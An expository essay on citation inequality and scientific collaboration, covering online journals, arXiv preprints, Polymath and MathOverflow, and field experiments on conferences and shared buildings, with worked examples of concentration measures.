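arXiv let physicists everywhere read the same papers, but papers from North America still received more citations than papers from elsewhere. Journals in other fields also moved online, often with decades of back issues. Researchers have since used citation records to test whether easier access to papers made recognition more equal. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured concentration in different ways.

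### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of citation concentration is the share of citations that goes to the top few percent of papers. Suppose a field publishes ten papers, which receive 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20 and 60 citations, or 100 in total. The top 10 percent is one paper with 60 percent of the citations, and the top 20 percent has 80 percent. This measure ignores how the other papers divide the rest.

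The Gini coefficient takes every paper into account. It is 0 if all papers have the same number of citations and close to 1 if one paper out of many has them all. With the papers in order from fewest citations to most, the formula is:

G = [sum of (2i − n − 1) × c(i)] / (n × total citations)

Here n is the number of papers and c(i) is the number of citations to the paper in position i. For ten papers the weights run from −9 to 9, so the sum is −5 − 3 − 2 + 3 + 15 + 40 + 140 + 540 = 728. Dividing by 10 × 100 gives 0.73.

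The Herfindahl index, which regulators use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares. In the example it is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.08² and so on, which comes to 0.41. Uncited papers add nothing to it, and it falls as a field grows. Merging the field with another that had the same ten counts would leave the Gini coefficient at 0.73 but halve the Herfindahl index.

Leaving out uncited papers can even reverse a trend. Suppose the two uncited papers each gain one citation. The Gini coefficient across all ten papers falls from 0.73 to 0.70. A researcher who leaves out uncited papers would instead find a rise, from 0.66 for the first eight papers to 0.70 for all ten.

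### Did online journals narrow citation?

The sociologist James Evans argued in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (*Science*, 2008) that online access had narrowed citation. He combined citation records from about 6,000 leading journals, going back to 1945, with a directory that had tracked online journals since 1998. The directory listed how many years of back issues each journal offered and whether they were free. His data covered 26 million articles in journals that had come online by 2006 and 8 million others that cited them.

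Evans compared each journal and subfield with itself as more of its issues went online, controlling for a steady trend over time and for the length of the citing articles and their reference lists. One more year of free online issues was associated with a 14 percent drop in the number of different articles cited. Ten more years of issues in paid archives were associated with a rise of nearly 20 percent in the concentration of citations within a journal, from 0.088 to 0.105 on the Herfindahl index. Citations also shifted towards newer articles.

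His most striking figure is a prediction that if a journal put five more years of issues online, both free and through paid archives, the number of its articles cited in a year would fall from 600 to 200. Five years is a large change, since the average in his data was only 1.85 years of issues online. The steady trend is also a weak control, because if citation habits changed everywhere after 1998 for some other reason, the change could appear in his equations as an effect of online access. Agrawal and Goldfarb avoided this problem in their BITNET study by giving every year its own constant.

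Free journals are the closest thing in the data to equal access. When issues were free, citations were spread slightly more evenly among the articles within a journal, but more citations went to the central journals in each subfield.

Evans thought the cause was the way people search. Readers who leaf through printed journals come across older articles and articles on neighbouring subjects. An online search lets them skip these, and links take them straight to work that others already cite. If readers treat those citations as a sign of quality, they will cite the same work, and small differences in citation counts will grow. This is plausible, but Evans did not observe anyone searching or browsing.

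Open Access News (2008) pointed out in response that people may also read widely and still cite narrowly. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *virtually invisible*, Philip Davis and his team at Cornell found that free articles attracted many more readers than subscription articles, but no more citations. Better access to a paper may therefore do little for its author's recognition.

### The long-run trend

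Larivière, Gingras and Archambault challenged Evans in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (2008), using data on 27 million papers. They counted the citations each year's papers received within two or five years of publication, and found that citations had spread across more of the papers. The table shows the percentage of papers that together received 80 percent of the citations within two years, so a higher figure means citations were less concentrated.

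| Field | 1990 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24% | 33% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 23% | 28% |
| Social sciences | 19% | 28% |

In medicine and the natural sciences, the concentration of citations rose from the 1960s until about 1990, an exception to the downward trend. The humanities showed no clear trend, and in 2005 only 7.2 percent of humanities papers received 80 percent of the citations. Larivière and colleagues also found a long decline in the Herfindahl index but attributed it to the growing number of papers.

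The two studies differ in more than their conclusions:

| | Evans | Larivière and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Citation records | 1945–2005 | 1900–2007 |
| Citations counted | Mainly those to articles from the previous 20 years | Those in the two or five years after publication |
| Uncited papers | Left out | Included in two of three measures |
| Comparison | The same journal or subfield with more or fewer issues online | Papers from different years |

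The last difference matters most. Evans acknowledged that the number of different articles scientists cited rose every year from 1965 to 2005, but he claimed that it would have risen faster if journals had stayed on paper. Suppose scientists cite 500 of a journal's articles in one year. Growth in research alone would raise this to 700, but online access lowers it by 100, to 600. Larivière and colleagues would correctly observe a rise from 500 to 600, and Evans would correctly estimate a loss of 100.

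Larivière and colleagues admitted that they had not tested the effect of online access, but still called Evans's finding "either a marginal phenomenon or an artefact". Their data do not support such a firm conclusion. The data do make it hard to believe that online access narrowed citation as much as Evans predicted, because other changes would have had to outweigh that effect while journals were moving online.

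Larivière later returned to the question with Kozlowski and Andersen. In *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière, 2023), they followed a fixed set of journals from 1980 to 2020. With uncited papers included, the Gini coefficient fell by 5 to 8 percent. When they looked back from each year's reference lists and left out uncited papers, it rose by 4 to 7 percent, as in the ten-paper example.

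They think this explains why Evans disagreed with the earlier study, but the explanation is incomplete. When uncited papers gain their first citations, the number of different papers cited rises and the Herfindahl index usually falls. Evans found that fewer different papers were cited and that the index rose. He had also tried to separate the effect of online access from the general trend.

A fall in the Gini coefficient may reflect little change in recognition if it comes from papers that went from no citations to one, so the share of citations going to the most-cited papers is more informative. Counting citations over two years, Kozlowski and colleagues found that the share going to the top 10 percent of papers fell from 50 to 44 percent, while the share going to the top 1 percent stayed at about 10 percent. Citations therefore spread somewhat beyond the most prominent papers. Most of the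 decline in concentration came between 1990 and 2005 or 2010, and Kozlowski and colleagues link it to the growing share of research from Europe and Asia. After that, concentration levelled off or rose, depending on the method.

### Scientists instead of papers

Citations can spread across more papers while a few scientists collect a larger share of them. *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) examined 26 million papers by 4 million authors, mostly in the natural and medical sciences. Between 2000 and 2015, the share of all citations going to the most-cited 1 percent of scientists rose from 14 to 21 percent, and the Gini coefficient for citation inequality among authors rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

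This can happen through co-authorship. Suppose the head of a laboratory writes three papers, each with a different student, and each paper is cited ten times. If every author gets credit for all of a paper's citations, the head has 30 and each student has 10, so the head has half the total even though the papers are cited equally. The head's share is the same if each paper's citations are split equally between its two authors. Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) reports that the increase coincided with growing teams and that the most-cited scientists were publishing more. Larger teams may be part of the cause, but Andersen says in Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* that this needs more research.

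Sun, Caccioli and Livan (2023), in *Ranking mobility and impact inequality in early academic careers*, found a different pattern when they compared authors only with others who had first published in the same year. Inequality in citations to their early work fell among those who started between 1986 and 2003, then began to rise among later starters. It also became easier to move up or down the ranking between the first five years of a career and the next five, although people at the very top and bottom tended to stay there. Newcomers' chances against one another may therefore have improved while established scientists pulled ahead of them all. But the study ranked only the roughly 20 percent of authors who kept publishing after five years, so it leaves out scientists who failed to gain a foothold and left.

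Citation inequality is also large within elite universities, so an affiliation with a famous university does not bring everyone there much recognition. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, found that at universities such as Princeton and Cambridge, 10 percent of the scientists received about 65 percent of the citations, while the less-cited half received about 3 percent.

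### Countries and preprints

None of these figures show whether peripheral scientists receive fewer citations than their work deserves. Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022), in *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries*, came closer to testing this. Using nearly 20 million papers, they compared how similar different countries' abstracts were with how often the countries cited each other. Leading countries received more citations than the similarity of their work would predict, and the gap grew over about three decades, during which journals moved online. Physics World's *citations in science are biased towards handful of nations* names Brazil, Mexico and Turkey among the countries that increasingly received too few. China went from too few citations in the 1980s and 1990s to more than most countries by the 2000s. Similar abstracts can describe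 work of different quality, so the gap is not purely a measure of bias.

Citations to preprints are more unequal than citations to journal articles. Miura and Sakata (2025), in *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite*, matched sections of arXiv and bioRxiv, a similar archive for biology, with journals of about the same age, subject and average citation count. Citations to the preprints had a higher Gini coefficient in every broad subject. Miura and Sakata found no sign that highly cited preprints attracted further citations more strongly than highly cited journal articles did, which counts against Evans's mechanism as the reason for the difference. Instead, authors with a strong record in journals had a larger citation advantage over average authors in preprints than in journals.

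Miura and Sakata suggest that readers are wary of citing an unreviewed paper by an author they don't know. If so, peer review helps unknown authors by giving readers a reason to trust their work, and an open archive removes that help. However, journal editors reject the weakest submissions, while an archive accepts papers of very uneven quality. That difference alone could make citations more unequal among preprints than among journal articles. The matched journals were also much smaller than the archive sections.

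### References chosen by AI

Language models now help some researchers choose references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the real papers that ten models cited had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in the same fields. This comparison exaggerates the models' bias toward highly cited papers, because people also cite such papers more often. In the ten-paper example, the median paper has 2.5 citations, but 60 percent of references go to a single paper with 60 citations.

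*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports a better comparison, in which models and human experts chose from identical lists of papers for 53 prompts. Every model concentrated its citations far more than chance would, but the experts showed no comparable effect. The models never cited some papers despite about thirteen opportunities. The models had not seen how often others cited each paper, so citations can narrow even when readers aren't copying each other's choices. Researchers who rely on these models could cite fewer papers even with free access to all of them.

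### Prestige and the spread of ideas

Prestige may also affect which ideas other researchers take up. In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) examined faculty hiring as one way this could happen. They used data on 5,032 professors at all 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. Only 18 of these departments had trained half of them.

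They tracked five topics through paper titles and found 241 cases in which a department took up a topic for the first time. They attributed a case to hiring if a new professor had already worked on the topic and continued to do so after arriving. They counted papers published up to two years after the move as earlier work, to allow for publication delays. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, they shuffled the titles among all the papers.

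| Topic | Through hiring | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modelling | 35% | 23% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |

Hiring accounted for 88 of the 241 cases, and its share was significantly above chance for every topic except deep learning. In 81 percent of the hiring cases, the topic moved from a more prestigious department to a less prestigious one, which is unsurprising, since few professors work at a more prestigious department than the one where they trained.

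Morgan and colleagues then simulated the spread of ideas. An idea starts in one department and can pass to any department that has hired one of its graduates. Each hire gives the idea one chance to spread, with probability p, which represents the idea's quality. Each department that adopts the idea can pass it on in the same way. If p is 0.1 and 60 departments have each hired one graduate of the first department, about six of them will adopt the idea straight away. If only two have, there is an 81 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9) that the idea goes no further.

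In the simulations, ideas from prestigious departments spread further than equally good ideas from elsewhere, especially when p was low. Morgan and colleagues summarised the trade-off with an adjusted probability:

p* = −p / log(1 − d)

Here d is 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth and so on. Ideas with the same p* spread about equally far. By this formula, an idea with a p of 0.05 from the top tenth spreads about as far as one with a p of 0.33 from the fifth tenth. An idea from the ninth tenth would need a p of 1.09 to match them, which is impossible.

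These results depend on several assumptions:

- Ideas travel from the department that trained a professor to the one that hired them, never in the other direction. A department that has placed no graduates elsewhere cannot spread even an excellent idea.
- Quality is a single number that is unrelated to prestige, and a famous name does not make an idea seem better than it is.
- The hiring links are fixed as they stood in 2011–12, and no department ever drops an idea.

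Morgan and colleagues argue that the true advantage of prestigious departments may be even larger, because people tend to think more highly of work from famous places. Top universities also prefer each other as co-authors, which could add to the advantage. But it could be smaller if other routes are more open than hiring.

Morgan and colleagues also tested a version of their model in which each department that adopted an idea could pass it to one randomly chosen department that hiring links could not reach. This helped the least prestigious departments modestly and left the top ones far ahead. But it does not represent arXiv well, because every department can read a paper there on the same day. Deep learning spread quickly, and hiring played no larger part in its spread than chance would predict. Morgan and colleagues suggest that it may have been an unusually good idea or a broader topic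 than the others they studied.

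## Newsgroups, Polymath and MathOverflow

arXiv and online journals let outsiders read finished papers, but Ginsparg had deliberately left conversation out of his archive. Researchers who wanted to talk used mailing lists, which send each message to every subscriber, and newsgroups, which were public message boards. By 1998 scientists in every discipline were using them, as the sociologist Uwe Matzat noted in *Science Communication and Internet Discussion Groups*. On an open list, a student anywhere could put a question to the leading people in a field without knowing any of them, although there was no guarantee of an answer.

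### Why researchers answer strangers

Answering a question takes time, and a stranger can rarely return the favour. In *Social Networks and Cooperation in Electronic Communities* (2001), Matzat tested three possible motives for answering: getting help in return, gaining status in the research community and meeting other researchers. His study of researchers' behaviour in 49 academic discussion groups found some support for the status motive, according to *The embeddedness of academic online groups in offline social networks*. On this account, researchers answer in public because colleagues whose opinion matters to them are reading. The group then depends on an existing circle of colleagues, but an outsider who asks a question still gets an answer.

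Growth can also undermine a list. In *Cooperation and Community on the Internet* (2004), Matzat describes Jones and Rafaeli's argument that new members add to a discussion only until there are more messages than people can follow, at which point some people leave. Matzat also cites a study of internet users in 1998–99, in which people who already had many contacts gained more new ones than people who had few. That study was not about scientists, but it fits the pattern of larger gains for the core.

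### Writing to someone for the first time

Genoni, Merrick and Willson, in *The use of the Internet to activate latent ties in scholarly communities*, studied how researchers first make contact. In 2004 they surveyed 107 academic staff and 139 research students at Curtin University in Perth, Australia. They asked how often respondents used the internet to write to researchers they did not know, and how often such researchers wrote to them. The table shows the percentages who answered "frequently".

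| Rank | Write to strangers | Hear from strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Research student | 13% | 15% |
| Associate lecturer | 27% | 13% |
| Lecturer | 24% | 16% |
| Senior lecturer | 21% | 29% |
| Associate professor | 25% | 40% |
| Professor | 43% | 50% |

The two lowest ranks of staff were more likely to write often than to hear from strangers often, and the reverse was true for the three highest ranks. One would expect this if most messages go from junior people to senior ones. But the groups are small. There were only 14 professors, so 43 percent of them is six people.

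Among research students who had been researchers before the internet, 62 percent said they were now more likely to write to someone they did not know, and 63 percent said the internet had made senior scholars easier to approach. Staff with the same experience were more positive on both questions. But 38 percent of all the students never wrote to strangers online.

The internet therefore seems to have helped junior researchers reach senior ones, but it also brought more attention to people who already had plenty. Among staff at senior lecturer level or above, 92 percent said strangers were now more likely to contact them, compared with 72 percent of lower-ranked staff. Three of the 14 professors said they had become less likely to reply.

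The survey probably makes online contact look more common than it was. Genoni and colleagues sent the invitations by email, and only 246 people replied at a university with about 2,900 academics and research students. People who cared about online communication had the most reason to respond. Genoni and colleagues also did not ask whether a first message led to anything further. They cite an earlier study by Koku, Nazer and Wellman, in which friendship, proximity and meeting in person were still the best predictors of who emailed whom.

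### The first Polymath project

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed on his blog that a large group should try to solve one research problem together, in public. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, publicised the idea on his own blog. Both had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

Gowers chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which Science News' *Mathematics by collaboration* describes as a version of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. On an ordinary board, a player can fill six of the nine squares without completing a line of three, but not seven. By the theorem, the largest share of the board that can be filled without completing a line shrinks towards zero as the board gains dimensions. More exactly, for any width k and any share δ above zero, there is a number N such that on every board with n ≥ N dimensions,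 anyone who fills at least δkⁿ of the kⁿ cells must complete a line.

Mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, but the proof used advanced tools from another branch of mathematics. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof of a special case, or an explanation of why there was unlikely to be one.

According to Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, Gowers set out fifteen ground rules, including one against writing anything that required participants to go away and calculate on paper, because he wanted everyone to see how the others were thinking. Such half-formed ideas usually stay within an invisible college, but here anyone could read them a few minutes after their author had them.

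Gowers and Tao each wrote posts about particular parts of the problem, and readers replied in the comments. After about 100 comments, one of them would summarise the thread and turn loose ideas into mathematical statements. Participants collected background material on a wiki. The group announced a proof within six weeks and posted the paper on arXiv in October under the name D.H.J. Polymath.

### Who did the work?

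Aron (2011), in *How to build the global mathematics brain*, reports that 39 people took part, from amateurs to university professors. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, mapped the links between 1,228 comments and ranked the comments by their importance to the final proof. A few people wrote most of the material, with Gowers and Tao the most prolific. But almost everyone contributed something influential, including people who commented only a few times. The importance of a contribution did not depend on its author's academic seniority.

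Scientific American's *Project Polymath* was less positive, calling the project a bit of a disappointment in one respect because six professional mathematicians had done most of the work. The two accounts are compatible, because one good suggestion can change the direction of a proof but someone still has to work out the details.

The result on seniority is encouraging, but it covers only 39 people, all of whom thought they had something to contribute. A professor and a student who both post may be equally useful even if the typical professor could contribute far more than the typical student.

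The best-documented outsider is Jason Dyer, a mathematics teacher in Arizona. He told Aron he could not follow all the advanced arguments, so he worked on a simpler puzzle, which was to find how many coins a player has to remove from a triangular grid before no equilateral triangle is left. The puzzle was not related to the theorem in the way he and others had suspected, but by exploring it he contributed significantly to the final proof. Dyer said he had previously thought no unsolved problem was within his reach.

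Whether such people gained recognition is less clear. The paper's pseudonym hid their names, although anyone could check the comments to see who had contributed what. In his original proposal, *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, Gowers argued that someone who made significant contributions to several projects might earn a reputation among readers of mathematical blogs. He admitted that this might not yet count for much.

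Cranshaw thought the fame of Gowers and Tao had attracted participants, since graduate students would not normally get to work with them. Tao replied that a project did not need a leading mathematician, only someone willing to spend time keeping the discussion coherent. He may be right about running a discussion, but an unknown organiser has a harder time attracting people.

### Later projects

The later projects did not make Polymath a common way to do mathematics. Gil Kalai, who administered some of them, said in *Strength in numbers* (2014) that the fourth and seventh had led to interesting results, the third and fifth had produced interesting approaches but nothing definite, and the second, sixth and ninth had barely started. Tao said that Polymath had not been "a game-changer" but was a valid alternative way to do research. By 2022 there had been sixteen projects, and five or six had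 led to peer-reviewed papers.

Participation stayed very uneven even in the successful projects, some of which had well over a hundred contributors. In four of the five projects with the most data, the most active tenth of contributors wrote about 80 percent of the posts, and in the other, the most active fifth did. Both the most active and the occasional contributors replied to others in their own group more often than their numbers of posts would predict. This could mean that active participants paid less attention to newcomers, or just that they were working on the same technical step at the same time.

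Occasional contributors still mattered. Some of them introduced ideas that changed the course of the discussion, and there was no obvious way to tell in advance who would do so. The number of posts on a given day also rose faster than the number of people taking part, roughly as:

posts ∝ people^1.46

When twice as many people took part, there were about 2.75 times as many posts (2^1.46). A larger crowd may have prompted the core participants to post more, but an exciting breakthrough would also have attracted more people and made everyone write more.

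The difficulty of a problem seems to affect how evenly people share the work. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, compared the research projects with "mini-polymaths", which used the same format for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A smaller group dominated the research projects than the mini-polymaths. The two were equally open, and dozens of people took part in each, so the entry rules cannot explain the difference. Research problems require more specialised knowledge and take longer, which gives people with little free time more opportunity to drop out.

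The speed of the discussion was also an obstacle. The first project's 1,228 comments averaged about 29 a day over six weeks. At that rate, someone who missed a long weekend would have come back to nearly 90 new comments, many of them technical and all ordered by time rather than subject. Gowers said that keeping up had taken more commitment than many people could manage. The rule against working things out in private let people see unfinished ideas, but it also favoured those who could check the blog several times a day.

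### MathOverflow

MathOverflow, a website for questions about research-level mathematics, opened in September 2009. Taking part requires much less commitment than Polymath, because a person can answer one question and never return. *Participation in an Online Mathematics Community* (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2012) describes how users rate each other's posts. They vote questions and answers up or down, and a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The scores add to the author's reputation, a running total that appears next to their name whenever they post. The person who asked a question can also mark the answer they like best.

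After about a year, some 5,270 people had posted 11,300 questions and 27,300 answers on MathOverflow. Only 16 percent of the questions had no answer. But just 2.4 percent of users, at most about 230 people, had written half of the answers. Contributors had written about five answers on average, but the median was one.

MathOverflow attracted many people early in their careers. In Tausczik and Pennebaker's survey of its more frequent users, 26 percent were professors, 40 percent had never published a mathematics paper, and 97 percent were men. The site was much less open to people without mathematical training. About 90 percent of those surveyed had been in a mathematics degree programme at some point, and users vote to close questions below research level. When someone asked what a standard technique was used for, one user suggested reading any introduction to the subject and voted to close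 the question.

A newcomer with a good question could get help that would be hard to find in a single department. In *Collaborative Problem Solving*, Tausczik, Kittur and Kraut follow a question from a user called A. Rex: "Is the theory of categories decidable?" This branch of mathematics is decidable if a mechanical procedure could settle every statement in it.

A professor objected that A. Rex's question was imprecise. Another, Joel David Hamkins, suggested two interpretations and answered both, and a third, François Dorais, supplied an exact formulation. After arguing about it, Hamkins and Dorais posted equivalent solutions to the general case at the same time. Neither was an expert in the area needed for the specific case A. Rex had asked about, but a day later another professor, Bjorn Poonen, used their answers to solve it. Of the nine people who contributed, Hamkins, Dorais and Poonen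 supplied the substantial solutions. Professors did most of the work, but they did it for whoever had asked. By contrast, when Nirenberg needed help in 1961, he had to hope that somebody in his building knew the answer.

### Does a famous name help?

Most surveyed MathOverflow users posted under their real names. One said he hoped a potential employer would notice that he had interesting things to say. Users who post under their real names can build a career on good answers, but voters can also see which of them are already famous.

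Tausczik and Pennebaker (2011), in *Predicting the perceived quality of online mathematics contributions from users' reputations*, compared the ratings of posts with their writers' reputations on the site and in mathematics generally. A better reputation of either kind was associated with higher ratings, even when the other was held constant. The two kinds of reputation were only moderately correlated, so some people stood higher on the site than their careers would suggest.

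Established mathematicians may write better answers, so this does not show that voters were biased towards famous names. An experiment could test for bias by showing voters the same answers with and without names. The closest evidence comes from r/science, a forum on Reddit where members can display an academic degree next to their name. Members who displayed one received more feedback than others who had been there for a similar time and posted content of similar quality. A doctorate or medical degree had about three times the effect of a lower qualification. On a more casual science forum, only the highest degrees made a difference. These comparisons depend on how well the researchers measured quality, but they suggest that status attracts attention even where anyone can post.

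### Fewer people answering

Reading an open forum or asking a question there takes little effort, but answering one takes expertise. On Stack Overflow, the programming site whose software MathOverflow adopted, nearly a third of people with at least five posts had only ever asked questions, according to *From Asking to Answering* (2020). The number of users who posted an answer within two years of registering was also falling.

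That decline began before language models could answer many programming questions, so they cannot be its only cause. The same decline may not occur on MathOverflow, where the questions are harder and a good answer can impress potential employers. Language models could still affect both sites in the same way. A student who asks a model may get an answer faster than on a forum, but no professor learns the student's name, and nobody else can read the exchange.

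## Conferences, shared buildings and remote work

Most research partnerships start in person, although a student on MathOverflow can get help from a professor they have never met. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) cites a survey in which most co-authors were working, or had once worked, in the same place. Likewise, most of the BITNET engineers' partners had once been at the same institution as them. If the decline-of-distance claim were right, researchers who can email each other should lose little by never meeting.

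Comparing researchers who meet with those who don't cannot isolate the effect of meeting, because people arrange to be near those they want to work with. Better evidence comes from cases in which chance, an experimenter or a pandemic determined who met while everyone still had email.

Meeting in person can help researchers find a collaborator, and it can help them work with one they already have. Suppose two chemists get to know each other because their laboratories share a corridor, and one of them then moves across town. If they needed the corridor only to get acquainted, they can carry on by email, but if their work depends on talking at the bench every day, it should suffer immediately.

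### Ninety minutes in the same room

In early 2012 Harvard offered its medical researchers up to $800,000 for projects on medical imaging. To apply, a team needed at least one member who had attended one of three evening events. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomly assigned the 402 participants to twelve rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their research ideas while the others walked round, and then the two halves swapped.

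Afterwards all the participants received a booklet by email with everyone's names, contact details and posters. Harvard also had a searchable online directory of its researchers. So two people who had been in different rooms could read about each other and get in touch as easily as two who had spent the session together.

Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 (0.28 percent) later applied for a grant together, compared with 33 (0.17 percent) of the 19,962 pairs who came on the same night but were in different rooms. At the lower rate, about eleven of the same-room pairs would have applied together anyway, so the sessions produced about eight extra partnerships. Boudreau and colleagues put the increase at 75 percent. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few partnerships, and the data are consistent with anything from no effect to about twice the estimated one.

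The published averages also show, approximately, which pairs benefited:

| | Applied together, same room | Applied together, different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of 820 pairs (1.3%) | 9 of 2,380 pairs (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of 5,880 pairs (0.14%) | 24 of 17,590 pairs (0.14%) |

All of the apparent gain came from people who already worked in the same area, such as neurology or cancer. They had the most reason to know of each other beforehand, but many evidently needed to meet before they applied together.

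The experiment may understate the effect of meeting, because people from different rooms could talk during a 15-minute break. Everyone also worked within the Harvard system, mostly on two campuses three miles apart, and strangers at different universities would presumably find it harder to get together. But a joint grant application is only the start of a project, and Boudreau and colleagues did not track what the teams produced.

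### New neighbours in Paris

A longer test began when France banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its links to cancer. The Jussieu university campus in Paris was full of it. From 1997 a separate agency cleared the campus one section at a time, moving laboratories in five large waves over 17 years. The laboratories often had to leave at short notice and had little say in where they went.

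Catalini's *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018) matched 39,527 papers from 1980 to 2010 to the laboratories and their locations. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one. Catalini used the same method as the BITNET study of engineers, but looked at whether a pair was now in the same building instead of whether both were on BITNET.

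After two laboratories became neighbours, their probability of publishing together in a given year rose by 1.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 2.5). Only 0.4 percent of all pairs publish together in an average year. Catalini describes the increase as 3.5 times, apparently by dividing it by that average. A model that counts joint papers gives a smaller increase, to about 2.5 times the previous number. Both effects are large, given that laboratories on the campus were only 170 metres apart on average.

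The agency did not assign buildings at random, so an influential laboratory might have arranged to be placed beside a partner it already wanted to work with. In that case, collaboration would probably have started to rise before the move. It rose only two or more years afterwards, which makes this explanation less likely. The delay also suggests that neighbours take time to find something to work on together.

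New neighbours influenced each other's research even when they didn't write together. After five years or more, the works they cited in their separate papers were 20 percent more similar. Catalini quotes the economist Robert Solow, who had expected to make a career in statistics and probability models until regular conversations with Paul Samuelson, in a nearby office, drew him towards mainstream economics.

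Catalini thinks the gain came mostly from laboratories that had little in common beforehand. The estimated increase was 1.8 points for pairs whose papers had used less similar keywords and 0.6 points for the rest, but the second estimate has a standard error of 1.3, so the true effects could be equal. The Harvard result suggests the opposite. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that ninety minutes is enough for two cancer researchers to notice a shared interest, while a chemist and a biologist need years as neighbours to find a common problem.

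A shared building may also draw attention away from people outside it. During the moves, the share of a laboratory's co-authors on campus who came from other laboratories in its building rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the share from other buildings fell by 3.7 points. The share of co-authors from abroad also fell, by 2.4 points, although this could be chance. Catalini suggests that laboratories turned inwards because the moves gave them worse neighbours than they would have chosen. If so, the disruption partly caused the fall in outside partners, and a well-planned building might avoid it.

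### A conference lost to a hurricane

Most researchers cannot work near all the colleagues they would like to meet, but they can go to a conference. In August 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The meeting usually has about 3,000 presenters. The association had already published the programme, so Campos and colleagues knew who would have been there.

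They compared these people with participants in the association's three previous meetings and in the 2009 to 2012 Midwest meetings, a similar annual conference. For each of the 17,467 political scientists in their data, they checked whether the person later wrote a paper with anyone else on the same programme, excluding co-authors of the paper the person was due to present. They left out working papers from the first year after a meeting and journal articles from roughly the first two and a half years, because work on these had probably begun before the meeting.

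Across all the meetings, 15.6 percent of participants later wrote with another participant. The cancellation lowered this share by 2.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 4.1), or about 16 percent. By a simpler count of pairs, 76 fewer collaborations formed than expected. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* gives the totals as 548 against an expected 624, although it describes them as papers.

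Political scientists could still email each other, and some tried to hold the meeting online. Inside Higher Ed (2012) reported that they were sharing papers under the hashtag #VirtualAPSA2012 and planning video discussions. These efforts did not make up for the lost meeting, but they were improvised in days, and an online conference planned over months might do better.

The cancellation did not noticeably reduce the number of papers that participants published. They seem to have found other coauthors. But the cancellation may have lowered the quality of the papers they wrote with each other. When two people from the cancelled meeting published together, their paper appeared on average in a journal five places lower in a ranking of 149 and was 9 percentage points less likely to be in a top-quarter journal.

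Campos and colleagues think conferences help people find better partners beyond their usual circle. They measured this with the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among a person's co-authors who have also written with each other. A high value means the person works within a clique. For example, four co-authors form six possible pairs, so if two of those pairs have published together, the coefficient is one-third.

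After the cancelled meeting, participants' coefficients were 0.006 higher than expected, a difference that chance could easily produce. When Campos and colleagues left out people who attended both conferences in the same year, the difference was 0.021 and statistically significant. This is some evidence that conferences loosen cliques, but the result depends on who is in the sample.

They also conclude that the cancellation specifically reduced collaboration between institutions. It fell by about 2 percentage points, while collaboration within institutions fell by about 1 point, and only the first drop was statistically significant. But collaboration between institutions was twice as common to begin with, so both fell by about 17 percent. Among people who were certain to have attended, collaboration within institutions did not fall at all, which better supports their conclusion.

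The clearest effect was on people with similar interests. Without the meeting, participants were about half as likely to find a co-author from the same broad programme theme. Being assigned to the same session made no detectable difference, so the schedule of talks may have mattered less than being in the same place for four days.

The main objection to this study is that universities also interview job candidates at the meeting, and a candidate who missed an interview might have left research or ended up in an unsuitable department. But the overall share of candidates who found academic posts was the same as in the years before and after. Campos and colleagues also found no clear drop in later publications among participants who had not published before. Some political scientists had called for a boycott of the meeting because Louisiana did not recognise same-sex marriages, but participants'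 earlier publications and collaborations showed little sign that the call had changed who signed up.

Papers from the cancelled meeting were also less likely to be cited within two years, even though political scientists could circulate them online. Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2016) found this in a study of about 31,000 articles, *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*.

### Working with someone already found

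The best evidence on whether established partners still need to meet comes from the Paris laboratories that moved apart. Catalini found no statistically significant change in how often these laboratories published together, and concluded that laboratories that know each other can keep collaborating at a distance. That would help explain why elite economics departments came to add less to their members' output, since an economist could keep working with a good partner after changing universities.

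His estimates are too imprecise to rule out harm from separation. In the model that counts joint papers, separated laboratories wrote 36 percent fewer of them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 66 percent fewer to 18 percent more. Laboratories that worked on similar topics became 2 percentage points less likely to publish together, though this drop is significant only at the 10 percent level.

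The quality of the joint work did change. In years when a pair published together, becoming neighbours was associated with 0.43 more papers in the most-cited quarter of their field, and separation with 0.34 fewer. Catalini argues that people who meet often can put more effort into a good idea because they spend less time explaining things and coordinating. But distance can also change which projects a pair takes on, so the difference may not come entirely from working face to face.

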